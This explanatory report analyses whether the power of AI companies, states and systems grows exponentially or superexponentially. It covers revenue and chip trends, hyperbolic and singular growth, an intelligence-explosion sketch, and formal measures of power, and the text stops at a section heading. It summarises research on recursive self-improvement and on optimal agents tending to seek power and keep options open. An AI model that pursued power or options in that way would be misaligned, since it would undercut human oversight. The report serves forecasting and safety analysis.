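# Measuring the power of AI actors: is its growth exponential or superexponential?

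## The question and why the answer matters

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast the power of its builders, its owners and the systems themselves is growing. Some think it grows exponentially, by the same proportion every year. Others think it grows superexponentially, by a proportion that keeps rising. The dispute is as much about how to measure power as about AI, because nobody can observe power directly. Forecasters instead use measurable proxies, such as money earned, chips bought and test scores.

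In 2026, two common proxies for AI power showed different trends. Revenue growth was speeding up, while growth in AI chip sales had slowed. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind the ChatGPT and Claude models, grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 7.5-fold in roughly the first seven months of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The computing capacity added each quarter through chip sales has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends.

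The choice of starting date explains part of this. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, when ChatGPT was new, and then only threefold in 2024, as You and Bye also report. A revenue series that begins in 2023 therefore slows before it speeds up, and its early part looks much like the chip series. But the starting date can't explain all of it, because from 2024 onward revenue growth rose while growth in chip sales stayed roughly level.

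### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic plots

A growth rate is a proportional change per unit of time. If a quantity goes from 1 to 3 in a year, its yearly factor is 3, and its continuous growth rate is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10 per year. Logarithms are convenient because they add when factors multiply, so two years of tripling give 2.20, the logarithm of 9. Doubling time, a more familiar way to express the same rate, is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the continuous growth rate. A quantity that triples every year therefore doubles every 7.6 months. Chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, so they double every nine months.

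The table compares a quantity that triples each year with one that grows 3-fold, then 5-fold, then 8-fold. Both start at 1.

| Year | Steady: size at year's end | Growth rate | Doubling time | Rising: size at year's end | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 3 | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| 2 | 9 | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 15 | 1.61 | 5.2 months |
| 3 | 27 | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 120 | 2.08 | 4.0 months |

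An ordinary graph is nearly useless for telling the two quantities apart, because both curve upward. Even the one that triples steadily adds 2 units, then 6, then 18. A logarithmic plot spaces its vertical axis by ratio, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, and the slope of the curve is the growth rate. Steady tripling becomes a straight line on this plot, while the other quantity still curves upward.

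Everyday usage blurs this distinction, so a headline about exponential AI may use the word loosely or strictly. In Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve*, "exponential" means that a number "keeps going up faster", which is true of both quantities in the table. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Ord (2026) uses the word strictly, for a constant relative growth rate.

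### Whose power?

In this report, an AI actor is a company, state or AI system whose power comes largely from developing, owning or being advanced AI. Examples include companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and states such as the United States and China. An AI system counts as an actor in its own right when the concern is what the system itself could do, regardless of who owns it.

Drawing one curve through all of these actors is misleading in several ways, most plainly because they grow at different rates. Countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years in recent history, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), whereas the two AI companies have lately doubled their revenue in months. A chart that follows states up to 2023 and companies after that will bend sharply upward at the join only because it switches from one to the other.

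Actors also overlap. Anthropic's sales are part of American output, so adding the company to the country counts the same money twice. Companies can be hard to separate from each other too. Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that some of what they invest returns to them as cloud spending. Epoch AI's table of the largest AI data centers lists owner and user separately, because the two can differ. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for example, but Anthropic uses it, so it is unclear which company's power the site adds to.

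A record can also grow at a different rate from any single company. In the same table, the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but different companies' sites have held the record at different times. No single company has necessarily grown at that pace, and one that came from behind to take the record will have grown faster. You and Bye add OpenAI and Anthropic together largely for this reason, since some of Anthropic's rapid growth came from catching up with a larger rival.

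### What hangs on the classification

How far ahead a forecast can be trusted depends heavily on the kind of growth. Errors compound even when the growth rate is constant. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It multiplies yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which it rounds down to 10. Over a decade, the rounding alone lowers the forecast by a factor of about three. The report also mentions an estimate of 6 for algorithms. Using 6 instead of 3 would multiply the ten-year forecast by two to the tenth power, or about a thousand.

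A rising growth rate makes this much worse. If the rate rises by a steady amount *a* each year but a forecaster assumes it stays constant, the forecast after *t* years is too low by a factor of e^(*at*²/2). With *a* at 0.075, that factor is 1.4 after three years and more than 40 after ten. A 1.4-fold discrepancy is easy to overlook in this field. Press reports nine days apart put OpenAI's run-rate revenue (recent revenue multiplied up to a yearly figure) around the end of September 2026 at nearly $70 billion and at nearly $50 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, attributes the difference in part to investors trying to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic. A rise in the growth rate that is too small to detect amid such discrepancies can still make a ten-year forecast badly wrong. Genewein and colleagues warn that under exponential or hyperbolic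 growth (hyperbolic growth is a kind of superexponential growth) the margins of uncertainty "rapidly explode", and that even a median forecast may then be a poor guide to decisions.

The answer also affects how much warning officials get. Suppose a law takes three years to go from draft to enforcement. Whatever it regulates will be 27 times larger by then if it triples every year, and 120 times larger on the rising path in the table. Past experience is also a worse guide when growth is superexponential. Under steady tripling, each tenfold increase takes about 25 months, so officials who watched the last one know roughly how long they have until the next. When growth reaches 8-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 13 months, and if the rate is still rising, the next one will be shorter.

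Ord worries about this in the case of recursive self-improvement, where AI helps to build its successors. Capabilities might then grow faster than safety research and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would also remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops could make social change 10 or even 100 times faster, though no trend yet shows this.

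Whether growth is exponential or superexponential does not determine how fast it is, however. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer showing that the growth rates of population and the economy increased over the last million years, but for most of that time the acceleration was far too slow for anyone to notice. Exponential growth can still leave institutions very little time if the rate is high. You and Bye calculate, "very naively", that AI revenue tripling every year would match the present size of the world economy in about six years. For a regulator, the current growth rate may matter more than whether it is rising, at least over the next few years. Limits of some kind will eventually flatten any real curve, so a claim of either exponential or superexponential growth applies only to a particular period.

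The distinction matters most for rivalry. Suppose a rival follows the same growth path as the leader, one year late. If both triple every year, the leader is always three times as large. If their growth rate rises instead, the leader could be 3 times as large after the first year, 5 times after the second and 8 times after the third, even though the rival is still only one year behind. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) compares this to cyclists in the Tour de France, where a thirty-second gap covers more road once the leader reaches a descent. A one-off increase from one constant growth rate to a higher one would widen the gap only until the rival reached the higher rate too. Forethought extends the argument to a single country outgrowing the rest of the world, but concedes that laggards might keep up by copying the leader's technology.

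### Three questions in one

The question "Is power growing superexponentially?" combines three questions about what power is, what scale to measure it on, and what the data can show. Two people can agree on every published figure and still give opposite answers if one takes power to mean money and the other takes it to mean the ability to carry out a cyberattack.

How fast power grows depends on how it is defined, even for a single stock of hardware. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives two growth figures for AI chips over one year. Raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, while the capacity to run AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, grew 4.6-fold. The lower figure is the right one for measuring how many calculations a company can perform, and the higher one for how much work its agents can do. Revenue is a less direct measure of both, since it also depends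 on prices and demand.

Measure-dependence is a separate problem, in which the same process can belong to different growth classes on different scales, even after everyone has agreed on what to measure. Suppose everyone agrees that power means capability, and effective compute grows tenfold every year. If each tenfold increase adds ten points to a test score, capability grows linearly, from 10 to 20 to 30. If each tenfold increase instead doubles the length of the tasks that a system can finish, capability grows exponentially. Both descriptions could be true of the same systems on the same dates. Genewein and colleagues accept that steady exponential growth in effective compute may bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between. The problem is smaller for dollars and chips than for test scores, because people broadly agree on what twice as many dollars means,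 but much less on what it means to be twice as capable.

The data cover only a few years and are ambiguous. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of how capable AI models are, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This could equally be the start of a steady acceleration or a one-off speed-up, and two rates are not enough to tell which. Epoch AI also sees some signs that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

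How fast revenue appears to be growing depends on the period measured. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, when it was more than 1,000% higher than a year earlier. The second-quarter rate is equivalent to multiplying revenue by about 35 in a year, and the third-quarter rate by a little under 5, while the year-on-year increase was a factor of about 12. Ehsan's October figure, a rise in run-rate revenue of roughly 14% in one month, is also equivalent to a yearly factor of a little under 5. The quarterly figures therefore show Anthropic's growth slowing sharply in the middle of 2026, although the two companies' combined growth that year was the fastest since 2023.

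## Exponential, superexponential and singular growth

A figure such as Anthropic's 47% for one quarter gives a growth rate for a single period. Whether growth is exponential or superexponential depends on how that rate changes as the quantity gets bigger. Most models of self-reinforcing growth express this in one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is the size of whatever is growing, dA/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time, k is a positive constant, and the exponent r sets how strongly growth depends on current size. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(r−1). If r is exactly 1, this rate is the constant k, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the rate falls as A grows, and if r is above 1, it rises. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

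| r | Shape of A over time | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Square root | 4 times as long |
| 0 | Straight line | Twice as long |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | Exponential | The same |
| 1.25 | Hyperbolic | 16% shorter |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | Half as long |

Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case of this equation because it occurs only when r is exactly 1. Ord shows how r could exceed 1 when AI does AI research. In a standard model of research, progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ, which is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. It also depends on the existing level of technology raised to a power 1 − β, where β is positive because people find the easy ideas first. If AI systems are the researchers, their number is in effect the available computing power multiplied by their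 efficiency, A. With computing power held constant, the exponents on A add up to r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is then faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, meaning that the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

A similar argument applies to a whole economy. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), output grows hyperbolically if doubling every input more than doubles output and if reinvestment can expand every input, including labour.

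### When the curve becomes infinite

With r above 1, the equation has a strange consequence. Rearranging it to dA/A^r = k dt and integrating from a starting size A₀ gives

1/A^(r−1) = 1/A₀^(r−1) − (r−1)kt

The left side shrinks towards zero as A grows without limit. The right side falls in a straight line and hits zero at a definite date:

t* = 1/((r−1)g₀)

where g₀ = kA₀^(r−1) is the growth rate at the start. By that date A has passed every finite size. Hyperbolic growth is growth of this kind, and its doubling time shrinks in a straight line to zero. Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa (2010), in *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations*, derive the same date for an equation that they use to model cracks in materials, which spread faster the longer they get.

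The date is very sensitive to r. For a quantity that starts with a growth rate of 1 per year, the date is one year away if r is 2, four years if r is 1.25, ten if r is 1.1 and twenty if r is 1.05. Someone who estimated r at 1.1, give or take 0.1, could say only that the date was at least five years away and might never come.

The starting size, on the other hand, matters only through the growth rate. This odd property became a point of dispute over *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One version of its timeline model concerned the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. The horizon started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the last. The doubling times (4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on) never add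 up to more than 45 months, however many there are. The pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned the rule into an equation and pointed out that the horizon reaches infinity after 45 months even if it starts at a nanosecond. In the notation above, the rule is hyperbolic growth with r at about 1.15.

titotal accepts that such a curve can be a fair approximation over a short period, and *AI 2027* did switch to another method before the infinity. The objection is that "superexponential" covers infinitely many curves, so a forecaster who picks this one owes readers a reason for it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since replaced the old model, and the group's median date for the full automation of coding moved about three to five years later. The group attributes the change mainly to better modelling of how AI automates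 AI research.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some limit will make the formula fail before t*. A hyperbola could still be a good model for the few years before it fails, and the quantity might grow by many orders of magnitude in those years.

### Superexponential growth without a singularity

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all faster-than-exponential growth does reach infinity at a finite date, which has encouraged people to treat superexponential and singular growth as the same. But this follows from making dA/dt proportional to a power of A, and it need not hold when growth depends on A in other ways.

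His more general equation is dA/dt = f(A), where f is any function that stays positive. The time needed to climb a small step dA is dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from A₀ all the way to infinity is the sum of those steps:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this integral converges to a finite number, the curve has a singularity, a date at which its formula becomes infinite. If the integral diverges, the curve stays finite at every date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Mathematicians call it Osgood's test, after a paper William Osgood published in 1898.

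Ord's main example is dA/dt = A log A. The growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so the growth is superexponential. But A stays finite at every date, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also grows without limit, though extremely slowly. Starting from A = 2.72, where the growth rate is 1 per year, A passes 1,600 after two years, 500 million after three, and 10^100 in less than five and a half. If the logarithm is squared, so that dA/dt = A(log A)², A becomes infinite exactly one year after the same starting point.

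Simpler tests miss this difference. *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) gives a necessary condition for a singularity, that f(A)/A grows without limit, and a sufficient condition, that f(A) grows at least as fast as A raised to some power greater than 1. Both of Ord's functions meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, and only one of them has a singularity, so the integral is needed to tell them apart.

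Ord thinks growth could plausibly fall in the narrow gap between exponential and singular growth, at a rate proportional to A log A, if the factors A and log A have separate causes. For example, suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's productivity rises slowly with that number, in proportion to log A. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because it avoids the infinity. Ord concedes that duplicated work or a shortage of easy ideas could easily push growth out of the gap.

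He also gives an example in which some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, the measure grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is about 1,300-fold in a year but never infinite. Someone who knew only the power-law equation would wrongly conclude that the growth must be hyperbolic. Hyperbolic growth accelerates much faster, because its doubling time falls by the same amount each month. If its growth rate were 10% a month at the end of month one and 20% at the end of month two, the measure would become infinite at the end of month three.

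Authors use these terms differently. Ord uses "singular growth" for any growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, and "hyperbolic" only for the power-law kind. Genewein and colleagues write that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity. This is true among power laws, but growth at a rate proportional to A(log A)² also reaches infinity at a finite date. In philosophy, "singularity" need not imply a mathematical infinity. *Against the singularity hypothesis* defines the hypothesis as the claim that some quantity, here the general intelligence of artificial agents, will grow at an accelerating pace and cause a discontinuity in human history. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that the economist William Nordhaus's 2015 tests of the singularity hypothesis do not distinguish growth that reaches infinity at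 a finite date from growth that only approaches it over infinite time.

### Why the length of the feedback loop matters

All these equations assume that growth feeds back on itself continuously. But AI development happens in steps, because a company has to train a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time, by analogy with population growth and the spread of disease.

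Growth that would become infinite in finite time under continuous feedback can stay finite if the feedback acts in discrete steps. For example, if dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years, A becomes infinite after one year. If A instead gains A² at the end of each year, it goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is still superexponential, but A always stays finite, because only finitely many steps come before any date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds for any growth rule, as long as each pass through the feedback loop takes at least some fixed minimum time.

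A singularity therefore requires loops that shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. Loops of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet it, because their generation times add up to one year. Loops of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their total grows without limit. A must also grow without bound as the loops go on. Ord proves that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for a singularity.

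The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. In his toy model, AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of the computer chips they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the AI systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The doubling time keeps halving, so the model fits infinitely many doublings into four years. Ord points out that the model leaves out the growing numbers of researchers and amounts of capital that better chips have required, the time it takes to put new manufacturing methods in place, and the limits set by physics.

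Perhaps the most surprising part of Ord's result is that the amount each loop adds to A hardly affects whether there is a singularity. He compares two cases. In the first, each loop multiplies A by 2^A, but the *n*th loop takes 1/*n* units of time, and there is no singularity. In the second, the *n*th loop adds only 1/*n* to A but takes 1/*n*^1.01 units of time. A then becomes infinite at about time 100, although by time 50 it has gained only about 69 units.

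A shrinking doubling time is therefore not evidence of a coming singularity. In the example where A grows by A² once a year, the doubling time approaches zero while the generation time stays at one year. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, since these bear most directly on whether growth could become singular.

Ord shows that a fixed delay in a feedback loop prevents a singularity, but not every kind of delay does. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) studies growth that depends on a fading memory of the whole past, including the most recent instant. Such growth can become infinite at a finite date, and in one of the paper's examples the quantity would not grow at all without the memory. So the obstacle to a singularity is a minimum delay, and the practical question is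 whether AI research has one.

Ord thinks there is very probably a minimum time for each round of AI improvement. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, in seconds. But scaffolding is a small part of what makes AI better at research, and the gains would soon run out if nothing else improved. Better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technique could take decades. If each of these has a minimum time, a powerful feedback loop would by default produce growth that is superexponential for a while but never singular.

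### Two definitions of "superexponential"

Two definitions of superexponential growth are in use, so people who agree on this mathematics can still disagree about whether a given curve is superexponential. Under the local definition, growth is superexponential over a stated period, such as 2024 to 2026, if the growth rate keeps rising throughout that period. Ord uses an asymptotic definition, under which a curve is superexponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential. This requires the growth rate to have no upper bound.

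The local and asymptotic definitions can conflict in either direction. If a growth rate starts at 1 per year and keeps rising towards 2 without ever reaching it, the growth is always superexponential in the local sense. But it fails the asymptotic test, because an exponential with a growth rate of 2 stays ahead of it forever. The reverse happens with the slow path to infinity in Ord's second case. Starting from 1, its growth rate falls until about time 63, so measurements up to then would show a steady slowdown, but the path eventually overtakes every exponential.

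Data can check only the local definition. The asymptotic definition depends on f(A) at sizes that nobody has observed, and weak growth at one size can be offset by stronger growth at another. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. He would still treat a rise of more than 1% in dA/dt when A rises by 1% as some evidence for an explosion, but he would also want to know how that response is changing and how far generation times can fall.

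Economists who work with historical series often classify growth one episode at a time. *Path-Explosive Behaviour in Economic Time Series* (2026) first detects an episode of sustained growth, then classifies it as growth at a roughly constant rate or growth that accelerates irregularly, as in most asset bubbles. Its terms could easily mislead readers of the AI literature, because growth at a constant rate counts as "path-explosive" under its strict criterion, while irregularly accelerating growth qualifies only under a looser one.

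Claims that AI revenue or computing power is growing superexponentially are therefore best read as describing only the period observed. Predicting that the growth will continue to a singularity requires a theory of what drives it.

### Three curves that start alike

Three example curves show that the early years reveal little about which kind of growth is under way. All three start at 1 with a growth rate of 1 per year. The first curve, e^t, is exponential. The second, e^(t + t²/6), is superexponential because its growth rate rises by 1/3 each year, but it never becomes infinite. The third, 1/(1 − t/4)^4, is hyperbolic. It solves dA/dt = A^1.25 and, by the formula for t*, becomes infinite at year four.

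| Year | e^t | Growth rate | e^(t + t²/6) | Growth rate | 1/(1 − t/4)^4 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1 | 3.21 | 1.33 | 3.16 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 1 | 14.4 | 1.67 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 1 | 90 | 2 | 256 | 4 |
| 3.9 | 49.4 | 1 | 623 | 2.3 | 2.56 million | 40 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 1 | 786 | 2.33 | Infinite | Infinite |

After one year, the singular curve is less than 2% below the non-singular superexponential one, and it stays behind for almost a year and a half. That gap is far too small to detect given the discrepancies in reported AI revenue. The plain exponential is only 14 to 15% below the other two after one year. The differences are enormous by year three, but most of the time to prepare has passed by then.

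Ord's blow-up condition separates the second and third curves. The second satisfies dA/dt = f(A) with f(A) = A√(1 + (2/3)log A), and the integral of 1/f diverges, so the curve stays finite at all times. For the third curve, the integral is exactly 4, so it becomes infinite in finite time. But applying the condition requires knowing f at every size up to infinity, and observations only cover the sizes reached so far.

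### One-off speed-ups

A growth rate can also rise once and then stay constant. Suppose a company's revenue triples every year until a successful product launch, and then grows 8-fold every year. Its growth is exponential both before and after the launch, but at a higher rate afterwards. Once the change is over, neither definition of superexponential growth fits, because the growth rate is no longer rising and a steeper exponential would outgrow the company's revenue.

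While a one-time rise in the growth rate is under way, however, it looks the same as continuing acceleration. If growth picks up over a year or so, the yearly growth factors might be 3, 5 and 8, which could also be the first three years of a path on which the growth rate rises forever. We can't tell the two apart before the fourth year, and even then a factor of 8 might be only a pause in the acceleration.

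Year-on-year reporting can also make a company's growth appear to accelerate steadily for a year when the growth rate has jumped only once. Suppose the rate jumps overnight from 3-fold to 8-fold a year. Year-on-year growth compares each month with the same month a year earlier, so until a year has passed, it still includes some of the slower growth from before the jump. It is a factor of 3.8 after three months, 4.9 after six, 6.3 after nine, and 8 only after a full year.

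Some forecasts of AI progress separate a one-time speed-up from sustained acceleration. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden first estimate that once AI had automated AI research, software progress would be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They then estimate a chance of about 60% that progress would keep accelerating after that jump, which leaves about a 40% chance that it would not.

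### Four phases of an intelligence explosion

Ord combines these ideas in a four-phase sketch of how an intelligence explosion, a runaway improvement of AI by AI, might go. At first, humans do the research and capability grows exponentially at a slow rate. Then AI takes over more and more of the work, the generation time falls, and growth becomes superexponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

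As a simple example, suppose each trip around the loop doubles capability and takes twelve months while humans do the work. Once AI starts to take over, each trip takes 10% less time than the last, down to a minimum of one month.

Someone who measures capability in the first phase finds a straight line on a logarithmic plot and correctly reports exponential growth with a doubling time of a year. The data contain no sign of what happens after that phase.

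Five years into the transition, the doubling time has fallen to about six months. An observer at that point would correctly report superexponential growth, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity five years later would fit the data very well. The hyperbola's forecast fails because, about ten months before the predicted date, the loop reaches its floor and capability starts to double every month. Capability is still finite on the predicted date, but it is more than eight billion times its level at the start of the transition, so an institution's preparations for the hyperbola would still have been worthwhile. In Ord's own version the floor takes effect gradually, so an observer late in the transition could notice that the growth rate was still rising, but more and more slowly.

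In the third phase an observer again finds a straight line, now rising about 4,000-fold a year, and would describe the whole record as two exponentials separated by a one-off speed-up. The second exponential depends on Ord's explicit assumption that each loop improves capability by the same proportion. Growth at the floor would be linear if each loop added only a fixed amount, and would stay superexponential, though never singular, if the proportional gain kept growing.

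In the last phase, the measured growth rate falls. In the simplest model of a ceiling, it falls linearly as capability rises towards the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90% of its maximum, so the curve looks exponential. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has halved. Ord mentions several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. Some of these are far below the limits of intelligence itself, so growth could level off early and might start again later with a new kind of chip or algorithm.

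## What "power" can mean, and which meanings can be measured

The equations in the last section can describe the growth of any quantity A, so a forecaster who applies them to AI actors has to decide what A stands for. "Power" can mean the resources an actor holds, its ability to bring about outcomes, its control over other people, or a lead so large that nobody could stop the actor. In a single year, a company can gain a lot of power in one of these senses and none in another. Some of the senses also rule out lasting exponential growth by definition.

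### Power as resources

Official statistics and company reports mostly treat power as a stock of useful things, such as money, soldiers, steel or computer chips. These things can be counted, and having more of them helps with almost any plan. A stock can grow linearly, exponentially or faster, limited only by physical and economic constraints, so under this meaning we can tell only from data which kind of growth is happening.

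Most actors hold several resources, however, and the total can grow by a rising percentage each year even when each resource grows by a constant one. Suppose an actor has 90 units of a resource that grows 3% a year and 10 units of another that triples every year. The total grows 23% in the first year, 51% in the second and 99% in the third, because the fast-growing resource makes up a growing share of it. Both parts are exponential, but the total is superexponential by the local definition, and someone who saw only the total might suspect a feedback loop. The size of the effect depends on how many units of one resource the forecaster treats as equal to one unit of the other.

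### When more resources bring no more power

Voting provides an exact example of how power can differ from resources. Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. The Banzhaf index measures each voter's power by how often that voter is critical to a winning coalition, meaning that the coalition would lose without them. Lionel Penrose invented the index in 1946, but it is named after John Banzhaf.

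| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical voters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | Both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | Both |
| All three | 100 | Only the holder of 50 |

The table has five critical positions. The largest shareholder has three of them and the other two have one each, so their shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The shareholder with 49 votes therefore has the same power as the shareholder with one vote.

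If the smallest shareholder buys votes from the middle one, its holding can grow from 1 to 49 without changing the index, because the two of them still have only 50 votes between them. If it instead buys just one vote from the largest shareholder, the holdings become 49, 49 and 2. Any two shareholders can then pass a motion, so each has 1/3 of the power. A shareholder's power can therefore stay the same for a long time and then jump, even if its holding grows smoothly.

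Even when the voting rules are fully known, a voter's measured power depends on which index is used. The Shapley–Shubik index considers every order in which voters could join a coalition one at a time, and measures how often each voter is the one who brings it up to the quota. In the original example, the largest shareholder does this in four of the six possible orders, so the index values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Neither index accounts for who is likely to side with whom. If the holders of 50 votes and 1 vote never voted together, the holder of 49 would matter far more than either index suggests.

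### Power as the ability to achieve goals

If resources can be useless, it seems better to define power by what an actor can do with them. Philosophers have long discussed the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this view into a formula for an idealized agent that moves between the states of a small, simplified world.

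In their model, a goal is a list that gives each state a reward. For each goal, they work out the most reward the agent could collect from its present state, and then they average over many goals. They call the result POWER:

POWER = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over goals of (V* − R)

V* is the best total reward the agent could achieve. The formula subtracts R, the reward for the state the agent starts in, because the agent had no control over it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get, and the factor at the front turns the total into an average per step. Without that factor, the result would tend to grow without limit as γ approached 1.

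Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that can never leave its present state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can choose between two states and stay in either, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With *n* states to choose from, its POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1), so nine states give 9/10 and ninety-nine give 99/100. Turner and colleagues prove that, in general, POWER cannot exceed the average of the highest reward anywhere in the world. An agent reaches this limit if it can get to any state in one step and stay there. If an actor's options doubled every year, its POWER would rise more and more slowly towards the limit.

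POWER also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can stay where it is or visit a second state that sends it straight back. Its POWER is 2/3 when only the next reward counts, and falls towards 7/12 as later rewards count for more, because the agent can't stay in the second state even when the reward there is higher.

The choice of goals is a more serious difficulty. If the only goal in the average is to be switched off, an agent that is already off has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues deal with this by swapping which states get which rewards. When one position offers a copy of all the useful options of another, plus some extra ones, any set of goals that favours the smaller position has a swapped version that favours the larger. The larger position therefore has at least as much POWER for at least half of the swapped versions. This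 works well for showing that most goals favour keeping options open, which was the paper's purpose. It is less useful for measuring growth, because it ranks two positions without showing how many times more powerful one is than the other.

### Power as influence, in bits

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which can be defined without reference to goals. *Empowerment* (2013) describes it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors later detect. In communication theory, channel capacity is the largest amount of information that a sender can reliably get through. Here the agent is in effect sending a message to its future self by changing the world.

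Empowerment is measured in bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes the two extremes: an agent whose actions do nothing has zero bits, and one with perfect control over N distinguishable outcomes has log₂ N bits. Two outcomes therefore give one bit, and 1,024 outcomes give ten. Unreliable control gives fewer bits, so a switch with two settings that does the opposite of what its user intends one time in ten provides only about 0.53 bits. Each doubling of the number of outcomes an agent can perfectly control adds one bit, so when that number grows exponentially, the agent's empowerment grows linearly.

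Empowerment describes what an agent could do, so an idle agent can have a lot of it. It also leaves out any effect that the agent can't perceive. A factory that pollutes a river without detecting the pollution gains no empowerment from doing so.

Maximum empowerment also depends on how often an actor can act. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an upper limit on empowerment over a fixed number of steps, which is the number of steps multiplied by the logarithm of the number of actions available at each step. With 16 possible actions, the limit is 4 bits per step. An AI system that acts ten times as often in a day therefore has ten times the maximum daily empowerment, even if it has no new kinds of action.

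Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure of goal attainment, which depends on the chance that a person would achieve each goal on a list if they tried. The two measures can differ greatly. For example, a prisoner whose cell has a panel of 1,000 lights, each with its own switch, could make 2^1000 patterns, so the panel alone would provide 1,000 bits of empowerment. A key to the door might add only one bit, but most prisoners would prefer it to the panel.

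Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared three measures in simulations of small random environments: empowerment, goal attainment, and how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They had designed the environments to avoid the worst known mismatches. The scores were correlated, but the same state scored highest on them only about half the time. A record of an AI system gaining more and more ways to affect the world therefore wouldn't show forecasters how fast its ability to get what it wants was growing.

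The attainment measure also has a ceiling. It is the logarithm of a sum of success chances, so with N goals on the list it can't exceed log₂ N bits. Once an actor achieves every goal on the list, its measured power can grow only if someone adds more goals.

### Power over other people

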